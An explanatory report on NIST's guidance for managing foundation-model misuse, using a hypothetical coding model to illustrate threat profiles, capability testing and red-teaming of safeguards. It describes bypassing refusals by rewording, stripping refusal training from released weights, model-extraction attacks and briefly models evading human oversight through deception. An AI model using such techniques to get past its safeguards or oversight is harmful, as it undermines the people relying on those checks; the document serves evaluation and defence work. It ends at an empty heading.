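# NIST's guidance on foundation-model misuse, adversarial machine learning and secure AI development

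## What the documents are and which order produced them

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods, technical standards and written guidance for industry and government. Its guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) includes a draft on how developers should manage deliberate misuse of powerful models (NIST AI 800-1), a classification of attacks on machine-learning systems (NIST AI 100-2) and practices for developing AI models securely (NIST SP 800-218A). NIST also distributes Dioptra, free software for testing how models perform under attack. NIST did most of this work, though not the classification of attacks, in response to *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

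### The force of voluntary guidance

NIST does not regulate AI companies. It does not license models or impose fines, and developers can legally ignore its AI guidance. The US AI Safety Institute, a unit inside NIST, wrote the misuse guidance. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), consists of "voluntary guidelines", and organizations may meet its objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate to the risks".

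Voluntary guidance can still shape what companies do. The Biden administration directed NIST to write guidelines "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards", meaning technical rules that companies and other interested parties agree on. A customer can also require compliance with a NIST publication in a purchase contract, which obligates the supplier to the customer but not to NIST. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) addresses organizations that acquire AI systems as well as those that produce them.

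### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is the general document behind the later ones, and NIST prepared it under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It applies to any AI system in any sector, and it defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It divides the work into four functions, which are Govern (set policies and responsibilities), Map (establish a system's context and what could go wrong in it), Measure (assess those risks) and Manage (decide what to do about them). An organization whose system presents unacceptable risk should stop development and deployment until it can manage that risk. Where no outside rules apply, the organization decides what is unacceptable, because the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Two short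 paragraphs on security list manipulated inputs, corrupted training data and the theft of models or data as common concerns, and refer the reader to NIST's cybersecurity frameworks. A company about to release a model that might help someone write malware would find a process for thinking about that risk in the AI RMF, but no test for measuring it.

### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data so that it can serve many tasks, including some that its developer never considered. The large language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. People call such models "dual-use" because the same abilities can do good or harm. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, can help a company repair its product or help a criminal break into it.

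Section 3(k) of the Biden administration's order gave the term a narrower meaning. A dual-use foundation model learns from broad data, generally through self-supervision, in which the data supply their own answers and people need not label each example. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next word of a text. A dual-use foundation model also has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts and that determine the model's output, and it can be used in a wide range of contexts. It performs, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

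The definition comes with three example dangers:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

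The words "such as by" precede the list, so other serious dangers can also qualify. A model meets the definition even if its developer provides it with technical safeguards against unsafe use. For example, if a developer trains a general model with 70 billion parameters, finds that it can write working attack code, and then trains it to refuse such requests, it is still a dual-use foundation model. The definition depends on the model's underlying ability, and a later user might undo the refusal training.

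The order contains no test for "easily modified" or "high levels of performance," and "tens of billions" sets a floor without an exact number. The floor is also a questionable measure of danger. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged in its 2025 draft that people can misuse many smaller, specialized models in harmful ways, and that the number of parameters is an imprecise guide to what a model can do. A small model for designing proteins would fall outside the definition even if its output were hazardous.

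NIST's misuse guidance differs somewhat from the three examples. The third example could describe a model that deceives its own developers with no malicious person involved. *Launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks*, a NIST web page on its progress under the order, instead describes the danger as "helping bad actors to carry out malicious activity in a deceptive and obfuscated manner". That wording fits guidance about deliberate misuse, and the 2025 draft expressly excludes accidental harms. Loss of control without a human wrongdoer thus appears to fall inside the order's definition but outside the guidance. The guidance also goes beyond the three examples by covering the generation of child sexual abuse material and of intimate images of real people without their consent.

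### The taskings and their deadline

Most of the documents came from instructions in section 4.1(a) of the order. The Biden administration gave these instructions to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to act through the director of NIST and in coordination with the Secretaries of Energy and Homeland Security. Everything in the section was due "within 270 days of the date of this order", which was 30 October 2023. NIST released its package on the final day, 26 July 2024.

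NIST's list of its responsibilities, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, also includes work on companies that sell synthetic DNA, on labelling and detecting AI-generated content, on a privacy technique called differential privacy, and on a plan for international standards. Most of the tasks had a 270-day deadline.

The first task in section 4.1(a) was to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. NIST responded with the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. NIST uses "profile" to mean a framework adapted to one sector or technology. This one describes 12 risks, including easier cyberattacks, the production of disinformation or hate speech, and "confabulation", where a system presents false statements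 as fact. It lists actions for each risk in a table, just over 200 in all, and each action corresponds to a part of the AI RMF. The profile is broader than the misuse guidance because it covers unintended false answers as well as deliberate attacks.

The order's second task was to produce a companion to NIST's existing Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF, published as SP 800-218), a catalogue of practices for reducing vulnerabilities in software of any kind. The companion had to cover generative AI and dual-use foundation models. SP 800-218A keeps the SSDF's structure and adds practices, tasks and recommendations specific to AI models, so a developer has to read the two together. According to NIST's release of 26 July 2024, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, a main reason for the addition was that an attacker can compromise a generative system through malicious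 training data, a problem that ordinary advice on writing code does not address.

NIST also had to start work on benchmarks and guidance for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially those that might be dangerous, as in cybersecurity and biosecurity. In response, it set up programmes, announcing its GenAI challenge on 29 April 2024 and launching ARIA, which tests AI systems in conditions closer to real use, on 28 May. The GenAI challenge focused on telling human-made content from AI-made content, not on biosecurity.

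The remaining taskings fall under red-teaming, structured testing in which people act as adversaries to find flaws in a system. The Biden administration told NIST to establish guidelines that would enable developers, especially those of dual-use foundation models, to carry out such tests. It exempted AI that forms part of a national security system. The work had to include guidelines on "assessing and managing the safety, security, and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models", the clause that the U.S. AI Safety Institute quotes in the 2025 draft as a basis for AI 800-1. The draft is broader than a red-teaming manual. Measuring misuse risk is one of its seven objectives, which also include planning, protecting the model from theft and responding to misuse after release. The draft has two other legal bases, the National AI Initiative Act and a presidential memorandum on national security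 of 24 October 2024, in which President Biden directly told the institute to issue guidance for developers on testing and managing these risks.

The last item required NIST to develop testing environments and help make them available, in coordination with the Secretary of Energy and the director of the National Science Foundation. NIST named Dioptra as its response.

NIST's progress page groups the tasks on benchmarks, testing environments and red-teaming guidelines under a single heading, and lists the misuse draft, Dioptra, ARIA and the GenAI challenge below it. The more specific matches between products and tasks in this account come from the July release and the footnotes to the 2025 misuse draft.

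### The package of 26 July 2024

NIST described the July package as five products delivered in response to the order. Three were final documents: the Generative AI Profile, SP 800-218A and *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST AI 100-5), which sets out how US organizations should work with others abroad on AI standards. NIST had released drafts of all three on 29 April 2024 and taken comments until 2 June, which left it less than eight weeks to revise them.

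The misuse guidance was at an earlier stage. In July, NIST released it as an "initial public draft", the first version open to outside comment, with comments due by 9 September 2024. The order required the Secretary to "establish" red-teaming guidelines within 270 days, and on a strict reading a first draft probably falls short of that. But the clause on dual-use foundation models is worded more loosely, as "coordinating or developing guidelines", which a draft can more plausibly satisfy.

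The fifth product was Dioptra, software that measures which attacks make a model perform worse and by how much. NIST suggested that government agencies and small or medium-sized businesses could use it to check developers' claims about their systems. The software predates the order. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media, for *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, that open development had begun in 2022 and that Dioptra had remained an early trial version until the day of the release. Its builders first made it for attacks on image classifiers, which are much narrower systems than the dual-use foundation models the order defines, so it was at best a partial response to a tasking about those models.

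The U.S. Department of Commerce's version of the announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, also covered work by two of its other agencies. The US Patent and Trademark Office had updated its guidance on which AI inventions qualify for patents. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration was about to publish a report on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. That report was policy advice to the White House and not part of NIST's guidance, although releasing model weights is also a difficult case for the misuse guidance.

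### The separate origin of the attack taxonomy

NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how machine-learning systems learn and respond, and of defences against them. NIST had circulated drafts before President Biden signed the order. NIST published the first full edition in January 2024, about six months before the July package, and did not count it among the package's five products.

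In an appendix to the AI RMF, published in January 2023, NIST had already observed that existing guidance could not comprehensively address several attacks on machine learning. These included evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong; model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model by querying it; and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. People who test or defend systems need shared names for such attacks before they can compare results. Dioptra's design reflects the same line of research. The three kinds of attack that SC Media listed for it in 2024 (evasion, poisoning of training data, and "oracle" attacks that extract information about a model or its data) come from earlier NIST work.

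The table lists the main documents and Dioptra. The misuse draft has the narrowest main audience, a model's initial developer. The U.S. AI Safety Institute focuses on this company because it believes the company knows most about how the model works, can reduce risks early and controls how others first get access. The draft gives smaller roles to cloud providers, platforms that host models, companies that build applications and outside evaluators.

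| Number and short name | Question it answers | Intended reader | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-1, AI RMF | How can an organization manage the risks of an AI system in general? | Organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | January 2023 |
| NIST AI 100-2, adversarial machine learning taxonomy | What attacks on machine-learning systems exist, and what can counter them? | People who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems | First full edition January 2024 |
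| NIST AI 600-1, Generative AI Profile | Which risks does generative AI create or worsen, and what actions address them? | Organizations applying the AI RMF to generative AI | Draft 29 April 2024; final 26 July 2024 |
| NIST SP 800-218A, SSDF community profile | How should secure software practices change when the product is an AI model? | Producers of AI models, producers of systems that use them, and buyers of those systems | Draft 29 April 2024; final 26 July 2024 |
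| NIST AI 800-1, misuse guidance | How should a developer manage the risk that people deliberately misuse its model? | Mainly the initial developers of foundation models | First draft 26 July 2024; second draft January 2025 |
| Dioptra (software, no document number) | How much does a given attack degrade a given model? | Model developers, buyers, testers and researchers | Version 1.0.0, 26 July 2024 |

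## Naming the threats and planning for them in the misuse guidance

NIST released the second public draft of its misuse guidance, NIST AI 800-1, on 15 January 2025. The draft sets out seven objectives, which are outcomes a developer should aim for, and suggests 20 practices for reaching them. Each practice comes with recommendations for carrying it out well and a list of documentation that could show whether the developer did the work and how well it went.

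The objectives are:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan to manage misuse risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk of releasing the model.
5. Mitigate misuse risk before release.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse.
7. Disclose how the organization manages misuse risk.

The first three objectives contain seven of the practices, and a developer can begin all of them before its model is finished. If a developer replaces a practice with one of its own, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that it keep similar records and explain why the alternative works at least as well. Some records may be too sensitive to publish, and a developer might share those only with national security authorities. The institute expects developers to return to earlier objectives as they learn more. It also warns that the practices cannot guarantee that nobody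 will misuse a model, and that current science may not allow a developer to achieve every objective in full.

### Seven challenges

The institute gives seven reasons for this caution. One is that foundation models serve so many purposes that nobody can list every possible misuse in advance. Another is that dangerous abilities are hard to predict, because parameter counts, training data and computing power are only a rough guide to them.

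Testing is difficult partly because a company may lack the time, infrastructure or specialist skills of a real attacker. Some realistic tests, such as trying to make a volatile substance, would be dangerous or unethical. A model's success at one task may be weak evidence of its ability at a similar one, and a cheap early test can suggest a danger that more realistic testing does not confirm. Few people have the expertise to judge chemical and biological risks, and some of the relevant information is closely guarded. Safeguards are also often brittle. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply when someone rewords them, and developers have few ways to check how well a safeguard would work in real conditions.

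A model is only one element of misuse risk. Serious harm usually requires several tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them. A person with correct instructions for making a toxin still needs ingredients, equipment and a way to spread it, and controls on the ingredients may do more to prevent an attack than any change to the model. The attacker may also have other tools that work better. A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge is weak evidence of risk until the developer knows who would use that knowledge, what else they would need and what they can already do without the model.

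### Forecasting what the model will be able to do

Consider a hypothetical company that plans to build a large general-purpose language model, especially good at programming. It will first offer the model through an API, which lets customers send requests to the model on the company's servers. Later it may publish the model's weights for anyone to download.

Because the company cannot test a model that does not exist yet, under Practice 1.1 it starts with proxy models, which are already deployed models with similar capabilities. It looks for evidence of how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks and how well their safeguards work. The best proxies are models that many people use and researchers have studied closely. Less similar models can help too. If a weaker model already helps criminals write malware, for example, the company should prioritize malware when it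 tests its own model.

Because a proxy can mislead, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends considering how the planned model differs from it, how those differences might change the model's abilities, and how complete and reliable the proxy's test results are. If the forecast is uncertain and the model might need stronger protection, the company should test more often during training and plan more safeguards. It can also let outside experts experiment with partly trained versions. This extends forecasting into training, although the institute wants developers to assess potential harm before they develop the model.

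The company would then record which proxies it chose, which of their abilities matter for misuse, and how much it expects the new model to differ from them. An outsider could later compare that forecast with the finished model.

### Writing a threat profile

Practice 1.2 calls for a list of threat profiles before training begins. A threat profile describes who might misuse the model, the sequence of tasks they would have to complete, how the model's abilities apply to each task, and the harm that could result. One ability can require several profiles, because a criminal group and a foreign government might use it in different ways.

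For the coding model, the company could begin with a ransomware gang that has modest skills and relies on off-the-shelf tools. Such a gang locks an organization's files and demands payment to release them. The harm is that a group of hospitals loses access to its patient records, cancels treatment and pays for weeks of repairs. The table sets out the chain of tasks.

| Task | What the gang can already use | What the coding model might add |
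|---|---|---|
| Choose targets and learn about them | Public information and slow manual research | Faster research on many targets at once |
| Trick an employee into giving access | Generic deceptive emails | A convincing message for each recipient |
| Find and exploit a flaw in a hospital's website | Free scanning and attack-testing tools | Help with flaws the tools miss, and working attack code |
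| Spread through the network and lock files | Off-the-shelf malware | Malware that suits each hospital's systems |
| Collect and hide the ransom | Cryptocurrency and criminal contacts | Little |

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses a similar method, dividing attacks on computer systems into seven steps and examining what AI adds to each.

The institute's appendix on cyberattacks recommends looking for bottlenecks, the tasks that currently limit an attacker, and describes three ways a model could relieve them. Automation lets the same people attempt more attacks. Attainment raises their chance of success, for instance by giving them more advanced techniques. Accessibility lets people who could not attack before do so. The gang would probably gain from automation and attainment. A lone beginner who needs coaching through every stage would gain mainly from accessibility,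 and the company should write a separate profile for that person.

The company also needs to consider how reliable the model has to be. A model that usually fails could still be useful for attack code, because the gang can test the code repeatedly on its own copy of a program. The same model might be of little use against a closely watched hospital network, where the gang may get only one attempt. Defensive software also matters, since an email filter may stop even a well-written message.

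A state intelligence service would have a different profile because it may already have skilled staff and custom tools. Help that makes a big difference to the gang might add little for the service. The company would worry more about whether the model could find flaws in well-defended products such as operating systems and firewalls.

The institute's glossary defines a threat profile slightly differently, as the malicious task, the actor, how the actor uses the model, and the mechanism that leads to harm. A developer that followed only the glossary might leave out tasks the model doesn't help with. Those tasks belong in the profile because an attack can fail at any of them.

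The company would also record how it selected the profiles, why it considers the list broad enough, and how it will add new ones. It should draw on real incidents, case studies or expert opinion to find gaps. The institute does not specify how many profiles are enough.

### Marginal risk

For each profile, Practice 1.3 calls for the company to estimate how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. The estimate can be in words or numbers, and the cyber appendix gives a simple way to calculate it. It should account for how many potential attackers exist, what motivates them, what physical or technical barriers they face and how well society can defend itself. The company should update the estimate when those conditions change.

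The company must also identify the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. The U.S. AI Safety Institute applies all of AI 800-1 to this added risk. NIST's announcement of the second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists a clearer emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes.

The institute cites *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which proposes six steps for analysing misuse risk. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and the existing defences, looks for evidence that the model adds risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. On their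 own, those six studies did not show that open-weight models had increased the danger, though they were not necessarily wrong.

One of Kapoor and colleagues' examples, the automated search for software vulnerabilities, is close to the coding model. Attackers could already use fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs to make it fail, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing attacks. Defenders could use similar tools to find and repair the same flaws. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open-weight models, and they judged the marginal risk low. They assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Their conclusion applied to the models of early 2024, so the coding company would have to test both assumptions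 again before relying on it.

The answer also depends on the baseline against which the company compares its model. The institute tells developers to account for tools that attackers already have, including existing AI models, but gives no further rule for choosing among them. Suppose the coding model is only slightly better at writing attack code than a rival's model from the month before. It adds little risk compared with that rival, but may add a great deal compared with the tools of several years earlier. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes developers using different baselines and warns that total risk can rise unnoticed when the baseline keeps moving. This problem is worse for downloadable weights because a developer cannot withdraw them, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out.

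One remedy, used in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), is to estimate the risk first without any language model and then with the model added. The coding company could make both comparisons and report them separately. That would be more than many developers have done so far. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

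The guidance suggests recording an assessment for each profile and, where the information is available, a comparison of past predictions about proxy models with what happened. The comparison is valuable because it could reveal that a company regularly underestimates misuse.

### Planning protections and deciding how much risk to accept

Under Objective 2, the company decides what protection each anticipated ability would need. If it expects the coding model to find serious flaws in common software, it might require user accounts, monitor them for signs of attack and give verified security teams early access so they can fix flaws first. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends weighing the benefits and drawbacks of such measures and setting out the evidence that they would be adequate.

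User accounts and monitoring protect only the API. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on a private computer without the company seeing any requests. The plan therefore needs separate protections for releasing the weights, or a clear condition under which the company would not release them.

Under Practice 2.2, the company estimates the staff, money and time it will need for security, research on safeguards, testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and plans how it will make release decisions. The suggested records include concrete steps to take if later tests show that the protections are inadequate. Writing these steps down early gives managers less freedom to lower the standard when a launch date is near.

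Like the AI RMF, AI 800-1 lets the company set its own risk tolerance, which may reflect legal obligations. The company can change that tolerance later, for example because of "increases in expected benefits." It could therefore accept more risk from the coding model because the model has become more valuable. This may be reasonable if, for instance, security teams use the model to repair thousands of flaws. But the company would be making this decision while it earns the revenue and hospitals bear much of the loss. The suggested records would show the criteria it used, but the guidance does not require an outsider to approve them.

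The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk as a limitation of companies' safety policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that these policies still differ in their risk levels and thresholds, and in the buffers they leave between test results and those thresholds. Two companies could therefore follow AI 800-1 carefully, agree on the evidence about a model and still make opposite decisions about its release.

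### Protecting the model from theft

Objective 3 concerns unauthorized access, which the institute distinguishes from unauthorized use. Unauthorized access generally means breaking into a system, while unauthorized use means misusing access that the developer granted. A criminal who breaks into the coding company's servers and copies the weights has gained unauthorized access. A paying customer who tricks the model into writing ransomware has engaged in unauthorized use, which the company would address mainly through the safeguards and monitoring in later objectives.

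Some attacks fit both descriptions. In an extraction attack, a customer sends many requests through the API and uses the answers to reconstruct part of the model. The institute lists these attacks among the threats to address under Objective 3, and its glossary defines unauthorized access to include obtaining, without permission, information that substantially helps someone recreate a model. The attack also suggests unauthorized use, because the customer had permission to send requests. The coding company should therefore watch for extraction attacks on the API as well as guard its servers.

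The objective includes the words "if necessary," so the company decides whether theft would matter. Theft of the coding model would clearly matter while the company offers it only through an API, because a thief could use it without account checks or monitoring. Theft would also matter before any planned release of the weights, because testing might show that the company should not publish them. Once the company has published a set of weights, keeping that set secret serves no purpose.

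Under Practice 3.1, the company estimates the risk of theft. It considers who would want the model and how skilled they are, how well its own security follows established guidance, and whether an employee might steal the weights or help an outside attacker. Security testers can try to break in and report how difficult it was. The institute's cyber appendix advises planning for the attackers in the threat profiles, which may include foreign governments. For the coding model, the likely misusers the company has listed are therefore also possible thieves.

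Under Practice 3.2, the company adopts protections that match the risk. It can block large data transfers, since a big model's weights take up a lot of storage. It can also limit the number of employees with access to the weights and use two-party control, which requires two people to act together. An appendix suggests logging employees' interactions with especially dangerous models. The records for Objective 3 are summaries of the security measures and of the evidence about theft, including results from any break-in tests.

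The firmest recommendation in the first three objectives concerns models whose safety depends on secrecy. A company should develop such a model only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorized access. If it learns that the risk has increased, it should "adjust or halt further development" until the risk is under adequate control, though the company decides what counts as adequate. If the coding company discovered halfway through training that a contractor's password for the weight storage had leaked, it could change the password, check whether anyone had copied the files and continue with tighter access. If it could not rule out that an intruder was still inside its systems, it should stop training until it could.

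## How the misuse guidance measures risk

A developer that has followed the first three objectives of AI 800-1 has forecasts and threat profiles for a model that may not exist yet. Under Objective 4, the developer tests the model itself. Practice 4.1 covers tests of what the model can do, and Practice 4.2 covers attempts to get past its safeguards against misuse. The developer needs both results because the hypothetical company's coding model might be able to write ransomware but reliably refuse to, or it might comply with every request but be too weak to help anyone.

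Most of the detail is in three appendices that NIST added in the second draft. Appendix C describes the kinds of tests developers can choose from. Appendix D applies the guidance to chemical and biological misuse, and Appendix E applies it to cyberattacks. Appendix E also includes a short calculation of how much risk a model's ability adds.

### Testing what the model can do

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with cheap, often automated tests that could show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are unclear or point to a possible danger, the developer moves on to more expensive, more precise tests. The coding company could begin with a few hundred short questions about insecure code, which a computer can mark. A low score would be some evidence that the model would be little help in finding flaws in a hospital's website. If the model does well, the company still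 doesn't know whether it is dangerous, and might then pay security specialists to watch it attack an isolated copy of a real network.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. Practice 4.1 therefore calls for improving the model's prompts, fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) and giving it scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Evaluators call this work elicitation. For cyber tests, the institute recommends giving the model the tools a human expert would use, such as a debugger, and reading records of failed attempts to see what went wrong. The testers should do this work on a separate set of practice tasks, because if they tuned the system on the test itself, the score would partly reflect their tuning.

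Attackers may still have more time and money than the testers. The coding company might give three engineers two weeks to get the most out of its model, while criminals and hobbyists can experiment for a year after release. Under Practice 4.1, the company has to account for this gap when it interprets the results. Appendix E suggests forecasting how much people will improve the model's performance after release, with a larger allowance if the model differs so much from earlier ones that existing scaffolding may not suit it. The institute gives no formula for the allowance.

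Computing power is part of the same gap, because a gang that can test its attack code repeatedly needs only one attempt to work. Suppose the coding model finds a certain flaw in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts at the same flaw probably fail for similar reasons, so the true figure would be lower, but the 5% score would still understate what an attacker who keeps trying could do. The institute therefore suggests recording or controlling the cost of each test, either to match what an attacker might spend or to compare two models fairly.

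Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. Many cyber tests use public material, and the model may have seen the answers in training. A model with internet access could also look them up during the test. Under Practice 4.1, developers should avoid overlap between test material and training data, and measure how much remains. Private test questions help. Canary strings also help. These are unusual pieces of text that test designers put in their files so that developers can recognize the files and leave them out of training data.

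The company should test during training, after training, and once the model is part of a product. It should also compare its results with what people have done with proxy models in the real world. If criminals made heavy use of a proxy that scored 30% on the same test, 30% is a worrying score for the new model. If nobody knows how well a widely used proxy performs in practice, the company could test that proxy in a realistic setting.

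The suggested records include the tasks used for each threat profile, the results, a sample of the test data and enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The company should also write down how it thinks each test relates to the misuse it is worried about, because an outsider could not otherwise judge what the scores mean for hospitals.

### Testing the safeguards

Practice 4.2 uses red-teaming to test whether an attacker could get past the safeguards. The red team needs a specific task and a measure of success. The coding company could ask its team to make the model produce a program that locks the files on an isolated test computer, and count the attempt as a success if the program works. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also recommends incentives and accountability to give the team a reason to keep trying.

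The company should choose people for their ability to complete the task. It should consider their relevant expertise, range of perspectives, independence from the developer and freedom from conflicting incentives, such as a manager's bonus that depends on the launch date.

The company then compares the team's skills, time and resources with those of the attackers in its threat profiles. If a ransomware gang could spend six months trying to get past the safeguards and the team has two weeks, the company can give the team extra access to the model or divide the task into easier pieces. The team should have at least as much information about the system as a real attacker would. The company should also consider waiving its terms of service and any legal claims against the testers, who might otherwise lose their accounts for testing the safeguards.

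Access ranges from a limited API to the model's code and parameters, and the institute asks developers to find the lowest level at which the team succeeds. If the team testing the coding model fails through the API but can remove the refusal training in an afternoon once it has the weights, the test supports an API release but not publishing the weights. Testing the model with and without its safeguards also shows how much protection they add.

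One tester who finds a working attack can make it available to everyone by publishing it. The company should therefore consider whether it would hear of a weakness before the public does, and how quickly it could fix it. It could change a filter on its own servers within hours, but not copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

A red team's failure is harder to interpret than its success. The safeguards may be strong, or the team may have been too small, too rushed or short of the right skills. The guidance suggests recording the team's expertise, resources, access and time, which a reader needs to know to tell these explanations apart.

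### The choices in designing a test

Appendix C sorts tests in five ways. The table lists them, with invented examples for the coding model.

| Choice | Options in Appendix C | Example for the coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Fixed questions; questions with tools; a computer the model can operate; interaction with people; physical work; a simulation | The model gets a command line and an isolated copy of a hospital network |
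| Grading | A known correct answer; a judgement using a rubric; an effect on the environment | The model passes if it retrieves a hidden file |
| Use of the model | The AI system works alone; a person works with its help | Beginners attempt the same task with and without the model |
| Conclusion | Absolute performance; performance relative to another model or to people | The model solves more challenges than a rival's model |
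| Closeness to misuse | Close match; safe substitute; one step of the misuse; similar skills; easier task | The model looks for flaws in short pieces of code |

Tests that are easy to run tend to be less informative about real use. Fixed questions, for example, don't show whether a model can act on its knowledge. Cyber abilities are easier to test than most because tests in a computer environment can be both automated and fairly realistic. Evaluators can plant flaws in real software or build an artificial network and see what the model does. Persuading an employee to reveal a password is harder to test automatically, because the outcome depends on how people respond.

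A computer can grade a question with one correct answer or check whether a program runs, but deciding whether a set of instructions would help a criminal takes more judgement. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that experts use a rubric for this, and warns that having another AI system apply the rubric can introduce further errors.

Whether to test the model alone or with a person depends on the threat profile. A gang would probably use the coding model as an assistant, and the gang's work may not divide neatly between the model and people. The institute recommends an uplift study in such cases. This approach partly answers an objection by SIIA (2024), a software industry association, that misuse risk depends heavily on who uses a model and how.

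Appendix D's advice on uplift studies would apply in other fields too. A study needs a comparison group without the model and enough participants to rule out an effect large enough to worry about. The organizers should test people's skills at the start instead of asking them to rate themselves, give them time to learn how to use the model, and stop the groups from sharing information. They should also look at the best performers as well as the average. If the coding model made little difference to 47 of 50 beginners but enabled the other three to break into the test network, the average would hide the most important result. NIST has since returned to uplift studies in a separate draft and to automated tests in NIST AI 800-2, which is the subject of *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026).

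An absolute conclusion, about what the model could do in the world, requires a test that closely resembles real misuse, such as finding and exploiting flaws in real software. A relative conclusion, about how the model compares with others, requires less realism. Many cyber tests come from "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. These puzzles are simpler than real software and are designed to be solvable and entertaining, so a model that solves 60% of them couldn't necessarily break into 60% of hospitals' systems. But if the coding model does worse on them than models already available to the public, it is probably not much better than those models at finding real flaws. Independent experts should check that the comparison makes sense.

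### Why failing an easy test can be good evidence

A simple test can rule out a danger but cannot establish one. Suppose that any model able to break into a hospital's website could also find an obvious flaw in ten lines of code. A model that cannot find the flaw then cannot break into the website. Finding the flaw doesn't show that a model can break in, since the website has far more code, less obvious flaws and someone watching for intruders.

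Practice 4.2 applies the same reasoning to red teams that work on a substitute for the real harm. The substitute should be no harder to carry out than the real harm, counting any difficulty that the safeguards add. Otherwise, the team might fail at the substitute while a criminal succeeded at the real thing.

A test of one step can also be informative. If the model has a 90% chance of completing each of four of the ransomware profile's five tasks and a 5% chance at the fifth, and the chances are independent, it will complete the whole attack only about 3% of the time. The 5% result is therefore far more informative about the complete attack than any one of the 90% results. This holds only when the model works alone. A gang could do the difficult step itself or buy the missing part from another criminal, so the same low score would be much weaker evidence about what a gang could do with the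 model's help.

The reasoning also requires testers to have brought the model to its best performance, because otherwise the failure may come from their testing. The easier task must be easier for models as well as for people, since a model can do well at something people find hard and fail at something they find simple. The U.S. AI Safety Institute expects experts to have some confidence in such rankings of difficulty even when they are unsure exactly how the tasks relate. When two tasks are only distantly related, it advises using the result only where a large error would be acceptable.

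Easy tests also become less useful as models improve. In its January 2025 draft, the institute noted that leading models often matched human experts on the simpler chemical and biological tasks, which limited what evaluators could learn from those tests. A model that passes an easy test must then take a harder one, so developers of the most capable models can expect to pay for expensive tests more often. The institute recommends that cyber tests include enough difficult questions to leave room for improvement and cover different types of flaw. A model that is good at finding errors in how a program handles memory, for instance, may be poor at finding design flaws in a login system.

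### How the chemical and biological appendix is organized

The U.S. AI Safety Institute begins Appendix D by separating states from non-state actors. It describes three non-state actors: an organized violent group, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone person or small group with little expertise. A developer compares their skills, time, access to materials and ability to use a model.

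The appendix then divides the barriers such people face into technical ones, which concern scientific skill; operational ones, which concern resources and logistics; and motivational ones, which include the belief that the work is too difficult to attempt. A model may lower one barrier and leave another in place. The developer chooses which scenarios to study closely by considering how severe the harm would be, how much the model adds and how likely it is to help someone overcome a barrier. Government agencies have a larger role here than in the rest of the guidance because they have threat information that companies lack.

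The institute lists four kinds of evaluation. Automated benchmarks are large sets of questions. Assistant tasks test whether a model can give usable guidance on a specific task. In expert assessments, specialists question the model and judge its answers. In uplift studies, researchers compare people who have the model with people who do not. The institute generally considers uplift studies more reliable than expert assessments because they measure what people can accomplish.

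When different methods give conflicting results for the same model, NIST advises caution, especially to avoid wrongly concluding that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer with little money can compare its model with one that others have already studied closely. If the older model's risk was manageable and the new model performs clearly worse on relevant questions, the new model's risk is probably manageable too.

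### Calculating the added risk

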